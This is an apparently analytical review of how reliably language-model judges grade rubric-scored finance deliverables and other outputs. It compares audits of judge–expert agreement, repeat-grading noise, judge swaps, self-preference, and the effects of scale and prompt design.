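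In an audit reported by Lu and colleagues, three experts independently scored 460 cases from the 23 items that the language-model judge grades as 0, 1 or 2. The experts agreed with each other on 89.4% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.85. The judge matched the experts' consensus on 86.7%, with a weighted kappa of 0.81. It scored 7.1% of cases too high and 6.2% too low.

Lu and colleagues received these results only as summary statistics, so they could not examine individual cases. The summary gives an overall agreement rate of 86.7%, but its separate rates for three groups of items imply 86.2%. The difference of about two cases changes nothing important, but nobody can find its source without the individual scores.

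Lau and colleagues compared their judge with investment bankers who graded the same agent-built deliverables. The judge agreed with the bankers on 88.2% of criteria (kappa 0.76), while the bankers agreed with each other on 84.6%. Lau and colleagues conclude that the judge is on par with a human grader. However, kappa between bankers ranged from 0.69 to 0.82, and on yes/no criteria a kappa of 0.82 requires agreement of at least about 91%, so some bankers agreed with each other more closely than the judge agreed with them.

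Graders disagreed most in the audit by Akyürek and colleagues, in which two experts and three language-model judges graded chat answers to 101 finance and law questions. Each question had two answers, one from GPT-5 and one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the benchmark's average of 17.6 criteria per question, each grader gave about 3,500 verdicts. The two experts reached a kappa of 0.589. If they marked about half of the criteria as met, they agreed on 79% of verdicts and disagreed on about one in five.

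| Grader compared with the experts | Average kappa | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agree with the experts slightly better than a second expert does when measured by kappa, but slightly worse when measured by macro F1. The experts' own two figures are also inconsistent. For any one set of yes/no verdicts, kappa cannot be lower than $2F-1$, where $F$ is the macro F1. The three judges' figures satisfy this, but the experts' macro F1 of 0.813 would require a kappa of at least 0.626, and their reported kappa is lower. The two figures may have been averaged differently, or one of them may be wrong. If the macro F1 is right, the experts agree with each other better than any of the judges agree with them.

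Put side by side, the audits look like this:

| Audit | Sample | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krumdick and colleagues | 20 deliverables | Correlation 0.986 | Correlation 0.627 |
| Poeltl and colleagues | 12 workbooks, 1,152 verdicts | Not compared | 96.4%, kappa about 0.88 |
| Lu and colleagues | 460 item scores | 89.4%, weighted kappa 0.85 | 86.7%, weighted kappa 0.81 |
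| Lau and colleagues | Deliverables with about 150 criteria each | 84.6%, kappa 0.69–0.82 | 88.2%, kappa 0.76 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | 202 chat answers | Kappa 0.589 | Kappa 0.535–0.605 |

The rows can't be used to rank the rubrics because the studies differ in both their criteria and their human graders. Poeltl and colleagues apply one list of criteria to every task and could tune their judge to it, while Akyürek and colleagues have over 19,000 different criteria. Lau and colleagues measured agreement among reviewers, who may already have discussed the rubric with its author. Graders who were new to these rubrics would probably agree less.

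### From single verdicts to total scores

A language-model judge can match an expert's total score while disagreeing on many single criteria, and the reverse can also happen. In the audit by Poeltl and colleagues, the judge gave 41 wrong verdicts on 12 workbooks, or more than three per workbook. But it missed 24 violations and reported 17 that did not exist, so its count of violations was only 7 too low, or 0.6 per workbook. If the mistaken criteria had similar weights, the totals would be almost right.

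Grading mistakes cancel out more fully when they go in random directions and the rubric is long. A judge that disagrees with a banker on 11.8% of 150 equally weighted criteria disagrees on about 18 of them. The totals typically differ by about 3 points if those disagreements go in random directions, and by 12 if the judge is more generous every time. On a question with 17 or 18 criteria and 20% disagreement, the totals typically differ by about 11 points even when the directions are random.

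The balanced mistakes that Lu and colleagues report should therefore have little effect on a total score. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, the judge's mistakes mostly raised the score, and averaging over ten or more items per workbook did not remove them. Anyone auditing a judge should report how many of its mistakes go each way, because overall accuracy does not distinguish between these two cases.

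Leniency matters less when graders compare two deliverables directly, because a lenient grader is lenient toward both. GDPval, a benchmark with work from 44 occupations, asks experts which of two deliverables they prefer. Poeltl and colleagues consider this method costly to scale and hard to reproduce. Direct comparison also produces a preference rather than a score, so a firm could learn which of two memos is better without learning whether either is good enough to send.

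### Why matching a second expert is a weak standard

Developers often argue that a judge is good enough if it agrees with an expert as often as a second expert would. When the experts disagree a lot, this asks for very little. Suppose that each criterion has a right answer, that every expert finds it with probability $a$, and that their mistakes are independent. Two experts then agree with probability

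$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

| Audit | Experts agree ($A$) | One expert's error rate ($1-a$) | Best possible agreement with one expert ($a$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 89.4% | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| Lau and colleagues | 84.6% | 8.4% | 91.6% |
| Akyürek and colleagues | about 79% | 11.6% | 88.4% |

A judge that matched the bankers as often as they matched each other would get 8.4% of criteria wrong, or about 13 of 150. A flawless judge would still disagree with a banker on 8.4% of criteria (last column), so a single expert's grades can't show whether a judge has become better than that expert.

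The judge and the experts also have to be compared with the same reference. In the audit reported by Lu and colleagues, the judge agreed with the consensus of three experts in 86.7% of cases, while individual experts agreed with one another in 89.4%. A consensus is right more often than any of its members, so a good grader can match it more easily. If the consensus was a majority vote, it was right about 99% of the time under the formula's assumptions. The judge was then wrong in about 13% of cases, more than twice an expert's 5.6%, which is a much larger difference than the published agreement figures suggest. These estimates are rough because the items have three levels instead of two.

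Whether the judge appears more accurate than a banker can depend on the reference it is compared with. If Lau and colleagues' figure of 88.2% is agreement with single bankers, the same arithmetic gives their judge an error rate of about 4%, half of a banker's. If it is agreement with a majority of three bankers, the rate is about 10%, which is worse than a banker's.

Even when a language-model judge and a human expert have equal error rates, their errors can also affect a benchmark's scores differently. When 20 experts share the grading, their different habits partly cancel out, whereas a single judge applies the same habits to every file. If the judge always accepts a certain kind of broken formula, every agent that produces it gains points on each task where it appears.

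The standard is defensible because someone who would otherwise rely on one human grader loses little by switching to a judge with the same error rate, and saves hours per deliverable. Lau and colleagues also cite a threshold of about 85% accuracy for using a judge's scores to train language models, which their judge meets. Training averages over a very large number of verdicts, but a decision about one buyout workbook depends only on the verdicts for that workbook, so it needs a better judge or a person who checks the important items.

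The formula rests on the assumption that each criterion has a right answer. If two experts disagree because both readings of a criterion are defensible, neither is mistaken. A more careful judge would not settle the disagreement, so someone would have to rewrite the criterion.

### What experts disagree about

Krumdick and colleagues found that the lead expert and the annotators rarely disagreed about whether numbers were correct, but they did disagree about whether a reviewer could check the workbook, whether someone could maintain it, and whether it was reliable. Graders can check a historical revenue figure against the filing. To judge whether a workbook is maintainable, they have to imagine someone else changing it later, and they will imagine different changes.

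This may also help explain why the totals agreed so well. On the buyout rubric, the category for workbook engineering and reviewability carries only 9% of the points. If most disagreements between annotators fell there, they could hardly change the total, even if they were frequent.

In the audit reported by Lu and colleagues, the judge's agreement with the experts fell as the items required more financial judgment:

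| Kind of item | Cases | Judge matches consensus | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to mechanical | 140 | 91.2% | 0.87 |
| Assumptions | 180 | 85.0% | 0.79 |
| Valuation | 140 | 82.9% | 0.75 |

With samples this small, the difference between the top and bottom rows is only just larger than chance would explain, and the difference between assumptions and valuation could easily be chance. The table compares the judge with the experts, so it doesn't show whether the experts disagreed more with each other on valuation. They may well have, since professionals who value the same company often choose very different discount rates.

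Two items from that rubric suggest why some are harder to grade consistently. On the number of shares, a workbook fails if it uses basic shares, passes if it uses diluted shares (which include shares that employees' options may create), and is excellent if it also builds the figure up from issues and buybacks. A grader can find each of these in the cells. On risks, the memo fails if they are "generic boilerplate" and passes if they are specific. Two experts can reasonably disagree about whether "competition may reduce margins" is generic or specific.

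Poeltl and colleagues also have criteria at both extremes. One forbids merged cells. Another is whether the workbook's structure is the best fit for its purpose, which graders could debate endlessly, so a violation counts only if the grader can describe a clearly better alternative. A third criterion is that formulas should be simple. It includes a suggestion to split any that nest more than about three functions, but it allows some complexity. This gives graders a common starting point and leaves borderline cases to their judgment.

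Experts find it much easier to agree that a criterion is fair than to agree on whether an answer meets it. When Akyürek and colleagues asked independent experts whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, the experts approved 93.9% of them. The writers had also been told to produce criteria that most readers would apply in the same way, but the two experts who graded answers with them reached a kappa of only 0.589. One sample criterion requires an answer to state four steps for a bank that is running short of cash, including "payment timing and netting". The grader can only choose yes or no, even if an answer covers half of that step by recommending delayed payments without mentioning netting.

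## Grading the same file again or with another judge

A judge that must answer yes or no about a half-met criterion may answer differently on its next run. Developers test this by having one judge grade the same files several times. They also have a different judge grade the files to test how much the choice of judge matters. A comparison of two judges is hard to interpret without repeat gradings, because some of the difference between them would also appear between two runs of either judge.

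### Repeated grading by one judge

Poeltl and colleagues had their judge, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, grade three agents' workbooks for 30 tasks, 90 workbooks in all, three times each. The judge gave the same verdict in all three runs on 90.0% of criteria, and the standard deviation of a workbook's total score was 3.0 points out of 100. Two gradings of the same workbook therefore typically differ by about 4 points. Averaged over the benchmark's 101 tasks, this noise falls to 0.3 points, so it barely affects an agent's rank, but it could matter to a firm that accepts only work above a certain score.

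If verdicts changed independently and all criteria had equal weight, the totals would vary by only about 1.8 points. The uneven weights explain some of the extra variation. The rest may come from verdicts changing together, because the judge works through all its criteria in a single conversation, where an early misreading of the layout can affect many later verdicts.

The pass verdict looks much steadier. Only 4 of 270 pairs of runs (1.5%) disagreed, because two of the 90 workbooks passed in some runs and failed in others. Most workbooks can't switch between pass and fail, since a wrong final answer fails them every time. Even at the best agent's 16% pass rate, only about 14 of 90 workbooks would pass, so two unstable ones are not negligible.

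Lu and colleagues call their judge five separate times on each item, with one vote per call. To see what effect voting has, they collected 15 votes per item on six workbooks and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them.

| Votes per item | Items that differ from their usual score | Kendall's tau between two regradings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 0.912 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.928 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.944 |
| 10 | 1.6% | 0.976 |

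A tau of 0.944 among six workbooks means that, on average, fewer than one of the 15 pairs changes order. This evidence is narrow because the six workbooks came from different agents and varied widely in quality, which makes them easy to rank. The votes also all came from one round of grading, so the experiment can't show whether the judge would score differently months later, after its provider has updated it.

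*SWE Atlas* reports the highest consistency. Its judge graded 30 written answers about code five times each and gave the same verdict every time on 506 of 510 criteria (99.2%).

These figures measure different things, but each can be converted into the chance that two runs disagree about an item. For example, if three runs split two to one on 10% of criteria, two of the three pairs of runs disagree on each of those criteria, so the chance that two runs disagree about a criterion is 6.7%.

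| Experiment | What the judge read | Published figure | Two single runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poeltl and colleagues | 90 workbooks | 90.0% the same in three runs | 6.7% |
| Lu and colleagues | 6 workbooks with memos | 3.1% unusual with one vote | 3–6% |
| *SWE Atlas* | 30 written answers | 99.2% the same in five runs | 0.3–0.5% |

The main reason for the gap is probably how much the judge has to search. The judge can read an answer about code in full and check whether it contains a particular point. In a workbook, a single cell among thousands can break a criterion that forbids fixed numbers in formulas, so the verdict depends on whether the judge finds that cell on a given run. Lu and colleagues avoid some of this variation by giving the judge the same excerpt, of at most 38,000 characters, for every vote. Increasing the number of votes from one to five lowers the share of unusual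 scores only from 3.1% to 2.2%.

In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick and colleagues found only a weak correlation between their judge's scores and people's. Their comparison does not show how much the judge's score would change on a second run, so noise could partly explain why the correlation was weak.

### What extra votes cannot repair

If every item had the same 3.1% chance of an unusual vote, a majority of five would be unusual only about 0.03% of the time. The actual rate is 2.2%, which implies that the unusual votes are concentrated in a few items on which the judge is almost evenly split. For example, if 8 of 15 votes give an item 1 and 7 give it 0, a single vote differs from the more common score 47% of the time, and a majority of five still differs 44% of the time. Giving tied items the lower level determines their score but doesn't make their unclear descriptions any clearer.

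Taking the majority of repeated grades works well when the judge makes a mistake only occasionally. In Poeltl and colleagues' test with planted faults, the judge graded 218 examples three times each and made 12 mistakes, getting ten examples wrong once and one wrong twice. A majority of the three runs would have left one mistake in 218, cutting the error rate from 1.8% to 0.5%. But the team had refined the judge on these examples, which would tend to remove mistakes that it made every time.

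It is less clear how many of the judge's mistakes on real workbooks are random slips rather than misreadings it repeats on every run. Poeltl and colleagues point out that all three runs agreed in 90.0% of cases, close to the 89.7% expected if each run were independently right 96.4% of the time, the accuracy they had measured against experts. Taken literally, this would mean that the judge has almost no repeated misreadings and that a majority of three runs would be right 99.6% of the time.

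That seems implausibly good. Whenever three runs split, at least one of them is wrong, so the splits alone imply an error rate of at least 3.3%. The total error rate against experts was 3.6%, which leaves only 0.3% for mistakes that the judge makes every time. Some criteria depend heavily on taste, and a judge could easily differ from an expert on these in every run. The 12 workbooks that the experts checked may have been easier to grade than the 90 in the repeat test.

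Votes also share the same evidence, so none of the five votes can reflect a fault outside the 38,000-character excerpt that Lu and colleagues use. The judge of Poeltl and colleagues can open any part of the workbook, but on every run it infers the formatting from stored settings instead of looking at the page. It also works out from the formulas whether extreme inputs would cause errors, instead of changing the inputs and recalculating.

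Rao and Callison-Burch had each of three language models judge chatbot conversations, combining three or five votes from the same model. Compared with a single vote, combining votes raised accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and lowered it by 2.0 to 4.1 points for GPT-5.4 nano. It raised accuracy by 2.1 to 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but kappa stayed near zero, so that judge was still hardly better than chance. They ran each setup only once, so the smaller changes may be noise.

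A panel of different judges can correct a misreading that only one of them makes, but weak judges can also outvote a good one. When Rao and Callison-Burch took the majority vote of all three language models, accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 60.4% for Gemini alone.

### Replacing the judge

Lu and colleagues had a judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol regrade 96 workbooks that their usual judge, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had already graded. The instructions, excerpts and voting rule stayed the same. The two judges gave the same score on 73.5% of items and were within one level of each other on 92.2%. On another 7.1%, they disagreed about whether the item applied, so it was apparently very rare for one to choose "fail" and the other "excellent". One of the five items with the least agreement was whether the memo's risks are specific.

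Run-to-run noise explains little of the disagreement between the two judges. They disagreed on 26.5% of items, while two five-vote gradings by the original judge would disagree on roughly 2% to 4%. The judges apply the descriptions differently, so more votes from either one would not bring their grades closer together.

The GPT judge was also stricter, by 5.0 points out of 100 on the judged items. Experts had found that the original judge scored too high about as often as too low, so the GPT judge is probably too strict. The order of the eight agents hardly changed, with only two of the 28 pairs swapping because the agent based on Kimi k2.7-code fell behind two others that had been at most 3.5 points below it.

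This stability is useful because the judged items largely determine the benchmark's ranking. When Lu and colleagues removed them, Kendall's tau with the full ranking was 0.68, compared with 0.89 when they removed the items checked by code.

Poeltl and colleagues replaced the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Fable 5.1, a stronger and more expensive language model. The two judges' totals for three agents' workbooks correlated at 0.901. Most of the difference between the judges could be noise. If the totals have a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, which is plausible for agents of such different ability, the 3-point noise alone would limit the correlation between two runs of the original judge to about 0.90.

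The verdicts on individual criteria suggest the same. The Fable judge's average was 1.91 points lower than the original judge's, and a criterion is worth a little under one point, so the Fable judge found about two more violations per workbook. It was the stricter judge in 60% of their disagreements, so a net difference of two implies that they disagreed on about ten criteria per workbook. Even two runs of the original judge would disagree on six or seven.

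When Poeltl and colleagues were first choosing a judge, they also found that stronger language models flagged more violations. A stronger judge may find more of the real faults, but the original judge flagged only 0.6 fewer violations per workbook than the experts did. Two more per workbook would exceed the experts' count, which would be too many unless the experts missed some faults themselves. The three agents stayed in the same order on both scores and pass rates.

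Two judges can rank systems in the same order even when the gaps between the systems' scores change a lot from one judge to the other. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges grade research reports from three systems on 65 questions, using 931 criteria in all.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 69.2 | 81.0 | +11.8 |
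| OpenAI DeepResearch | 62.0 | 77.1 | +15.1 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 57.9 | 61.8 | +3.9 |

Both judges produce the same ranking, but OpenAI's lead over Grok is 4.1 points with one judge and 15.3 with the other. Gemini's lead over OpenAI is statistically significant with the Sonnet judge (p = 0.003) but not with the Gemini judge (p = 0.219). In the benchmark developers' earlier published scores, which used an older Claude model as the judge, OpenAI led Gemini by one point.

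The two judges disagreed on 28% of the criteria about critical analysis but only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth. The choice of judge therefore matters much more for some criteria than for others, which the overall kappa of 0.53 doesn't show.

Broad scales seem to leave even more room for disagreement. In *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, Ahuja (2026) tested four language models on five kinds of capital markets work, such as extracting the terms of a debt deal. Four judges scored the results from 0 to 5 on seven qualities. For decision usefulness, which asks whether a banker could act on the output, the average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.52, and the highest for any quality was about 0.54. The scale's descriptions may be part of the reason, since judges have to distinguish "acceptable with review" from "strong with minor review".

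An average over four such judges would have a reliability of about 0.81 by the Spearman-Brown formula, which is enough to separate models that are far apart. All four judges ranked the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B last, and its average of 3.15 was almost a point below the next-lowest average. The other three models averaged between 4.09 and 4.31, and Ahuja treats them as indistinguishable.

Rankings in these experiments therefore stayed the same under a different judge when the agents' scores were far apart, but agents with similar scores could swap places. Absolute scores changed with the judge. With a pass mark of 70, none of the three research systems would pass under the Sonnet judge, and two would pass under the Gemini judge. A developer could try to correct for this by having both judges grade a sample and subtracting the average difference, but that works only if the difference is similar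 for every agent. It ranged from 1.9 to 6.1 points in the test by Lu and colleagues and from 3.9 to 15.1 in the table above. *SWE Atlas* recommends fixing the judge's version and comparing agents only under the same judge.

### Judges and work from their own family

A judge that favors its own developer's language models could distort a ranking even if it grades everything. Krumdick and colleagues saw signs of this, but with only one judge they could not tell favoritism from good work. A second judge from another developer makes it possible to test for favoritism. Suppose each judge gives its own developer's agent $b$ extra points, and the true gap between the two agents is $q$. The measured gap is then $q+b$ with one judge and $q-b$ with the other, a difference of $2b$.

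Poeltl and colleagues ran this test on the agents based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The Claude agent trailed by 11.28 points under the GPT judge and by 11.58 under the Claude judge. Favoritism would have made the gap smaller under the Claude judge, but the gap was 0.30 ± 0.65 points larger. Even if the 0.65 is a standard error rather than a full margin of error, an average bias of more than about half a point per judge is unlikely.

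Lu and colleagues found a similar but less precise result. When the GPT judge replaced the Claude judge, scores on the judged items fell by 5.2 points for workbooks by Claude agents and by 4.8 points for workbooks by other agents. The 0.4-point difference is well within chance (p = 0.71), but the sample was too small to rule out a bias of about 2.5 points. Both judges ranked the Claude Fable 5 agent first, about 5 points ahead of the agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the GPT judge placed a competitor's agent above the one built on its own language model.

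In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, the Gemini judge gave Gemini's own research system higher scores than the Sonnet judge did, but the gap between the judges was even larger for OpenAI's system, which is not what favoritism would produce.

Ahuja used judges from three families to limit the problem, but two of the four judges were Claude models, as were the two language models with the highest averages. If both Claude judges had favored Claude work by about 0.4 points on the 5-point scale, that alone would explain the 0.2-point lead over GPT-5.5.

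None of these tests can detect a preference that all the judges share. If judges from every model family overrate tidy workbooks with confident memos, changing the judge won't remove the bias, and only human graders can reveal it.

### Variation between an agent's attempts

These experiments all grade a fixed set of files, but an agent's work can vary in quality much more between attempts than the grades for one file vary between grading runs. *SWE Atlas* gave each agent three attempts at every coding task. The agent based on GPT-5.4 passed 43.5% of its attempts but passed all three on only 29.2% of tasks. The 14.3-point difference comes from tasks it passed once or twice, which make up between 21% and 43% of the total.

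Noise in the judge can't explain most of this. In the repeat test, the four unstable verdicts could have changed the result of at most 4 of the 30 answers (13%), and probably fewer, because an answer that fails any other criterion fails anyway.

Most of the finance benchmarks don't allow this comparison because they recorded only one attempt per task. Lu and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of their ranking by resampling the tasks, which shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of tasks but not whether an agent would do as well on a second try. Poeltl and colleagues say they preferred testing more agents to repeating runs.

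For an agent that makes $m$ attempts at each of $n$ tasks, with a judge that grades each file $r$ times, the variance that repetition causes in the agent's average is

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_N^2/r}{m\,n}.$$

Here $\sigma_A$ is the standard deviation between attempts at the same task, and $\sigma_N$ is the run-to-run noise of the judge. If $\sigma_N$ is 3 points and $\sigma_A$ is, for illustration, 10, the average over 101 tasks has an error of 1.04 points. Grading every file three times reduces the error only to 1.01, while a second attempt at every task reduces it to 0.73. At the roughly $28 per attempt that Poeltl and colleagues spent, the second attempts would cost about $2,900 per agent.

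In their test of reasoning effort, the agent based on Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 90.1 at the maximum setting and 88.3 at the high setting. This 1.8-point gap could be luck, although it seems too large to come from noise in the judge alone. If each average covers all 101 tasks, that noise would typically produce a gap of only 0.4 points. But if attempts vary by 10 points, repeating both runs would typically change the gap by about 1.5 points, even before counting any change in the judge.

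## Experiments that change the scale, the instructions or the file

Grading a file twice shows how much its score varies, but not which part of the grading setup causes the variation. To find out, researchers have changed the scoring scale, the judge's instructions or the file while keeping everything else the same. Most of these experiments used short answers, essays or research reports, so their results apply only partly to workbooks.

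### Yes/no or partial credit

The most direct comparison of yes/no criteria with partial credit comes from Sharma and colleagues. They collected 303 reports that three commercial research systems had written on 101 questions. Nine expert annotators and three judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. To get yes/no verdicts, Sharma and colleagues counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

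The judges' macro F1 against the experts ranged from 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels and from 0.72 to 0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

The comparison is too weak to support that, because nobody graded the reports on a yes/no scale. It only compares two ways of counting the same verdicts. Merging two levels can't lower exact agreement, because graders who chose the same level still agree, and some who chose different levels now agree too.

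Macro F1 also starts from a lower base when there are three levels. Suppose two graders assign levels at random, and each puts a share $p_k$ of the criteria at level $k$. The expected $F_1$ for that level is then about

$$\frac{2p_k^2}{p_k+p_k} = p_k.$$

The shares add up to 1, so random grading gives a macro F1 of about 0.50 with two levels (yes/no) and 0.33 with three. The published figures average 0.73 with two levels and 0.55 with three. The two-level average is 46% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and the same relative performance with three levels would give 0.64. The measure therefore accounts for about half of the drop, and the other half probably reflects real difficulty with the middle level.

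Agreement on total scores is a separate question. The counts below are invented for 100 criteria of equal weight and give F1 values close to the published ones.

| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partially | Judge: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: satisfied | 48 | 6 | 6 |
| Expert: partially | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert: not satisfied | 6 | 5 | 15 |

Merging the three levels into two raises macro F1 from 0.53 to 0.74 and exact agreement from 66% to 75%. But with three levels, which allow partial credit, 22 of the 34 disagreements are worth only half a criterion, while all 25 disagreements after merging are worth a full one. If disagreements go in random directions, the two graders' totals on a rubric with 26 criteria, the average in this benchmark, would typically differ by about 8 points with partial credit and 10 without. The tier arithmetic predicted this trade-off between more frequent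 disagreements and larger ones.

Partial credit also narrows the gap between the best and worst of the three systems, from 12.8 points to 11.1, without changing how the three rank. Dropping partial credit widens the gap by 15% but, in the invented example, increases the error by 20%. On this evidence, neither scale is clearly better for telling the systems apart.

If graders actually gave yes/no verdicts, they might also agree less than the merged verdicts suggest, because each would have to decide alone how to count a half-met criterion. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges agreed with expert annotators on 89% to 98% of the rubric items that the experts marked as violated, but less often on those the experts accepted. According to the paper, this is probably because judges and people treat partial fulfillment differently. Sharma and colleagues avoided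 this problem by counting every half-met criterion as a failure for both the judges and the experts.

### More levels and longer scales

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) used Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight language model, to grade students' short science answers with two, three or five labels. Accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34, so chance doesn't explain the whole decline in accuracy.

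The five labels are not tiers, however, because "contradictory" and "irrelevant" describe different kinds of bad answer rather than successive steps in quality. The judge's most common mistake, confusing "correct" with "partially correct" in both directions, is still relevant to tiers.

In the same experiment, Deng and colleagues tested whether agreement between repeated votes identifies the reliable grades. They had the judge grade each answer ten times and withheld the grade unless enough votes agreed.

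| Labels | Votes that must agree | Answers graded | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 55% | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Two | 95% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five | 55% | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five | 95% | 54.0% | 64.1% |

A 95% threshold requires all ten votes to agree. Even when they did, the five-label grade was wrong more than a third of the time. About 53% of the grades that the stricter threshold withheld were correct. A stronger judge would probably make fewer errors.

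Changing a scale's numerical range is different from changing the number of levels. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Every grader scored every item on all three scales. Graders could give fractional scores, so they could make equally fine distinctions on each scale.

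They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2+\sigma_{\text{rater}}^2+\sigma_{\text{residual}}^2}.$$

The three terms are the variance due to differences between items, the variance due to differences in leniency between raters, and the remaining variance. Unlike Pearson correlation, this measure falls if one rater is consistently more generous. Agreement between the average human score and the average language-model score was highest on the 0–5 scale, lower on 0–100 and lowest on 0–10, so it did not fall steadily as the scale got longer.

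The best scale also varied by benchmark, and each benchmark had only 25 items in this comparison. On open-ended tasks, such as judging summaries, the same judge gave noticeably different scores when the scale changed. Some of the difference may be noise, because the judges ran with their usual randomness. The result is a reason to avoid comparing scores from different scales, but weak evidence for any particular number of tiers.

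None of these experiments isolates the effect of the written description that a tiered rubric gives for each level. The nearest evidence is a practical account in the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which presents a family of language models. Its evaluation used five-point scales with a description for every level, and switched to yes/no for some criteria because five levels were too fine for even expert graders to apply accurately. The report also cites research suggesting that scales without such descriptions may match human scores better, but it kept the descriptions so that readers would know what each score meant.

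### One request or many

A long rubric can reach a judge all at once or in pieces. Poeltl and colleagues have their judge work through every criterion in one conversation, while Lu and colleagues make separate requests for each item. RAND, a US research organization, published a broad comparison of such choices in April 2026. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five ways of instructing a judge:

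- **Single rubric:** one request contains the whole rubric and the text to grade.
- **Rewritten rubric:** a language model first makes the rubric more detailed and structured.
- **List of items:** the judge gets a separate yes/no question for each expected point, and the answers are added up.
- **Split criteria:** a language model breaks a general rubric into smaller criteria, and an algorithm sets their weights using synthetic examples.
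- **Optimized prompt:** software called DSPy revises the instructions to reduce errors on synthetic examples.

The four benchmarks contain school essays, chatbots' responses to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and logs of agents trying to order DNA. Experts had already graded all of them. The error measure is the average distance between the judge's score $x_i$ and the experts' score $y_i$, as a share of the scale's range $R$:

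$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{nR}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i-y_i|.$$

In the main result, this error was 9 to 25 percentage points lower with the single rubric, but the baselines were weaker language models that also received a single rubric. The difference therefore shows the benefit of a stronger judge, not of simpler instructions.

To compare the instructions fairly, the next table averages the published errors over the same five judges, which were based on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, a smaller version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

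| Benchmark | Single rubric | List of items or split criteria | Rewritten rubric | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 12.9% | 15.6% (split) | 13.5% | 25.8% |
| Harmful requests | 11.9% | 25.7% (split) | 45.4% | 20.5% |
| Biology questions | 16.8% | 14.6% (list) | 18.2% | 21.5% |
| DNA orders | 5.8% | 9.2% (list) | 11.7% | 19.0% |

The single rubric has the lowest average error on three of the four benchmarks. Three administrative assistants who graded some of the same essays had an error of 15.9%, about the same as the judges with split criteria.

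The biology benchmark is the most similar to a yes/no workbook rubric, because experts had listed between 1 and 22 expected points for each question. It is also the only benchmark on which the single rubric did worse than separate questions. Separate questions mainly helped the weaker judges. They reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5% but raised GPT-4.1's from 12.0% to 14.4%. With only 48 answers, the smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

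The poor results for split criteria are weak evidence about rubrics that experts wrote item by item. Experts gave each essay one overall grade, so the judge's scores on newly invented criteria had to add up to the experts' general impression. For the harmful requests, the 0–3 score is the sum of three people's votes, so a 1 or 2 means they disagreed. There is no particular reason to expect a rubric that measures how harmful a response is to reproduce that disagreement. With a tiered workbook rubric, experts grade the individual items, so the judge's item scores can be compared directly with theirs.

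Some of the largest errors may have come from faulty prompts. With the optimized prompt, four of the five judges had exactly the same error on the DNA orders, 18.8%. This would happen if they gave every log the same score.

Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default for open-ended tasks. It is a reasonable starting point to test on workbooks, but their evidence for that use is limited. An essay fits easily into one request and gets one score, whereas the buyout rubric requires 37 item scores based on cells scattered across a workbook. The DNA logs are the closest to a workbook in length, since they can run to tens of thousands of tokens (pieces of words). The single rubric did better on those logs, but each log still received one score, from 0 to 6.

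By contrast, *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites a study of essay scoring and instruction following in which splitting the rubric into a separate request for each criterion tended to help. Representative examples also tended to help, while greater rubric complexity hurt. Whether splitting helps may depend on where the criteria come from and how many of them the judge can handle at once. All five methods in the RAND study, including the simpler ones, used a rubric, and the *FrontierFinance* judge matched people far less well without its rubric.

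### Rewording the criteria

Sharma and colleagues also changed the wording of their criteria. Adding short examples raised the judges' macro F1 by 1 to 4 points. Having a language model rewrite each criterion as a single sentence of about 100 words lowered macro F1 by 15 to 22 points. For yes/no verdicts, this left it between 0.51 and 0.56, barely above chance.

The rewriting instructions help explain this fall. The language model had to preserve the original meaning but also add missing information and more facts that a report should cover, so a report could easily satisfy the original criterion and fail the longer one. If the experts' verdicts still referred to the original wording, which seems likely, the judge and the experts were partly grading different things.

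Better wording can also improve agreement between judges without making them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, clarifying rubrics without using human grades made judges agree more with each other but no more with people. A rule such as "award 20 points if the memo names at least three risks" would probably have this effect, because judges could apply it consistently but it would reward a list of three generic risks, which an expert might consider worthless.

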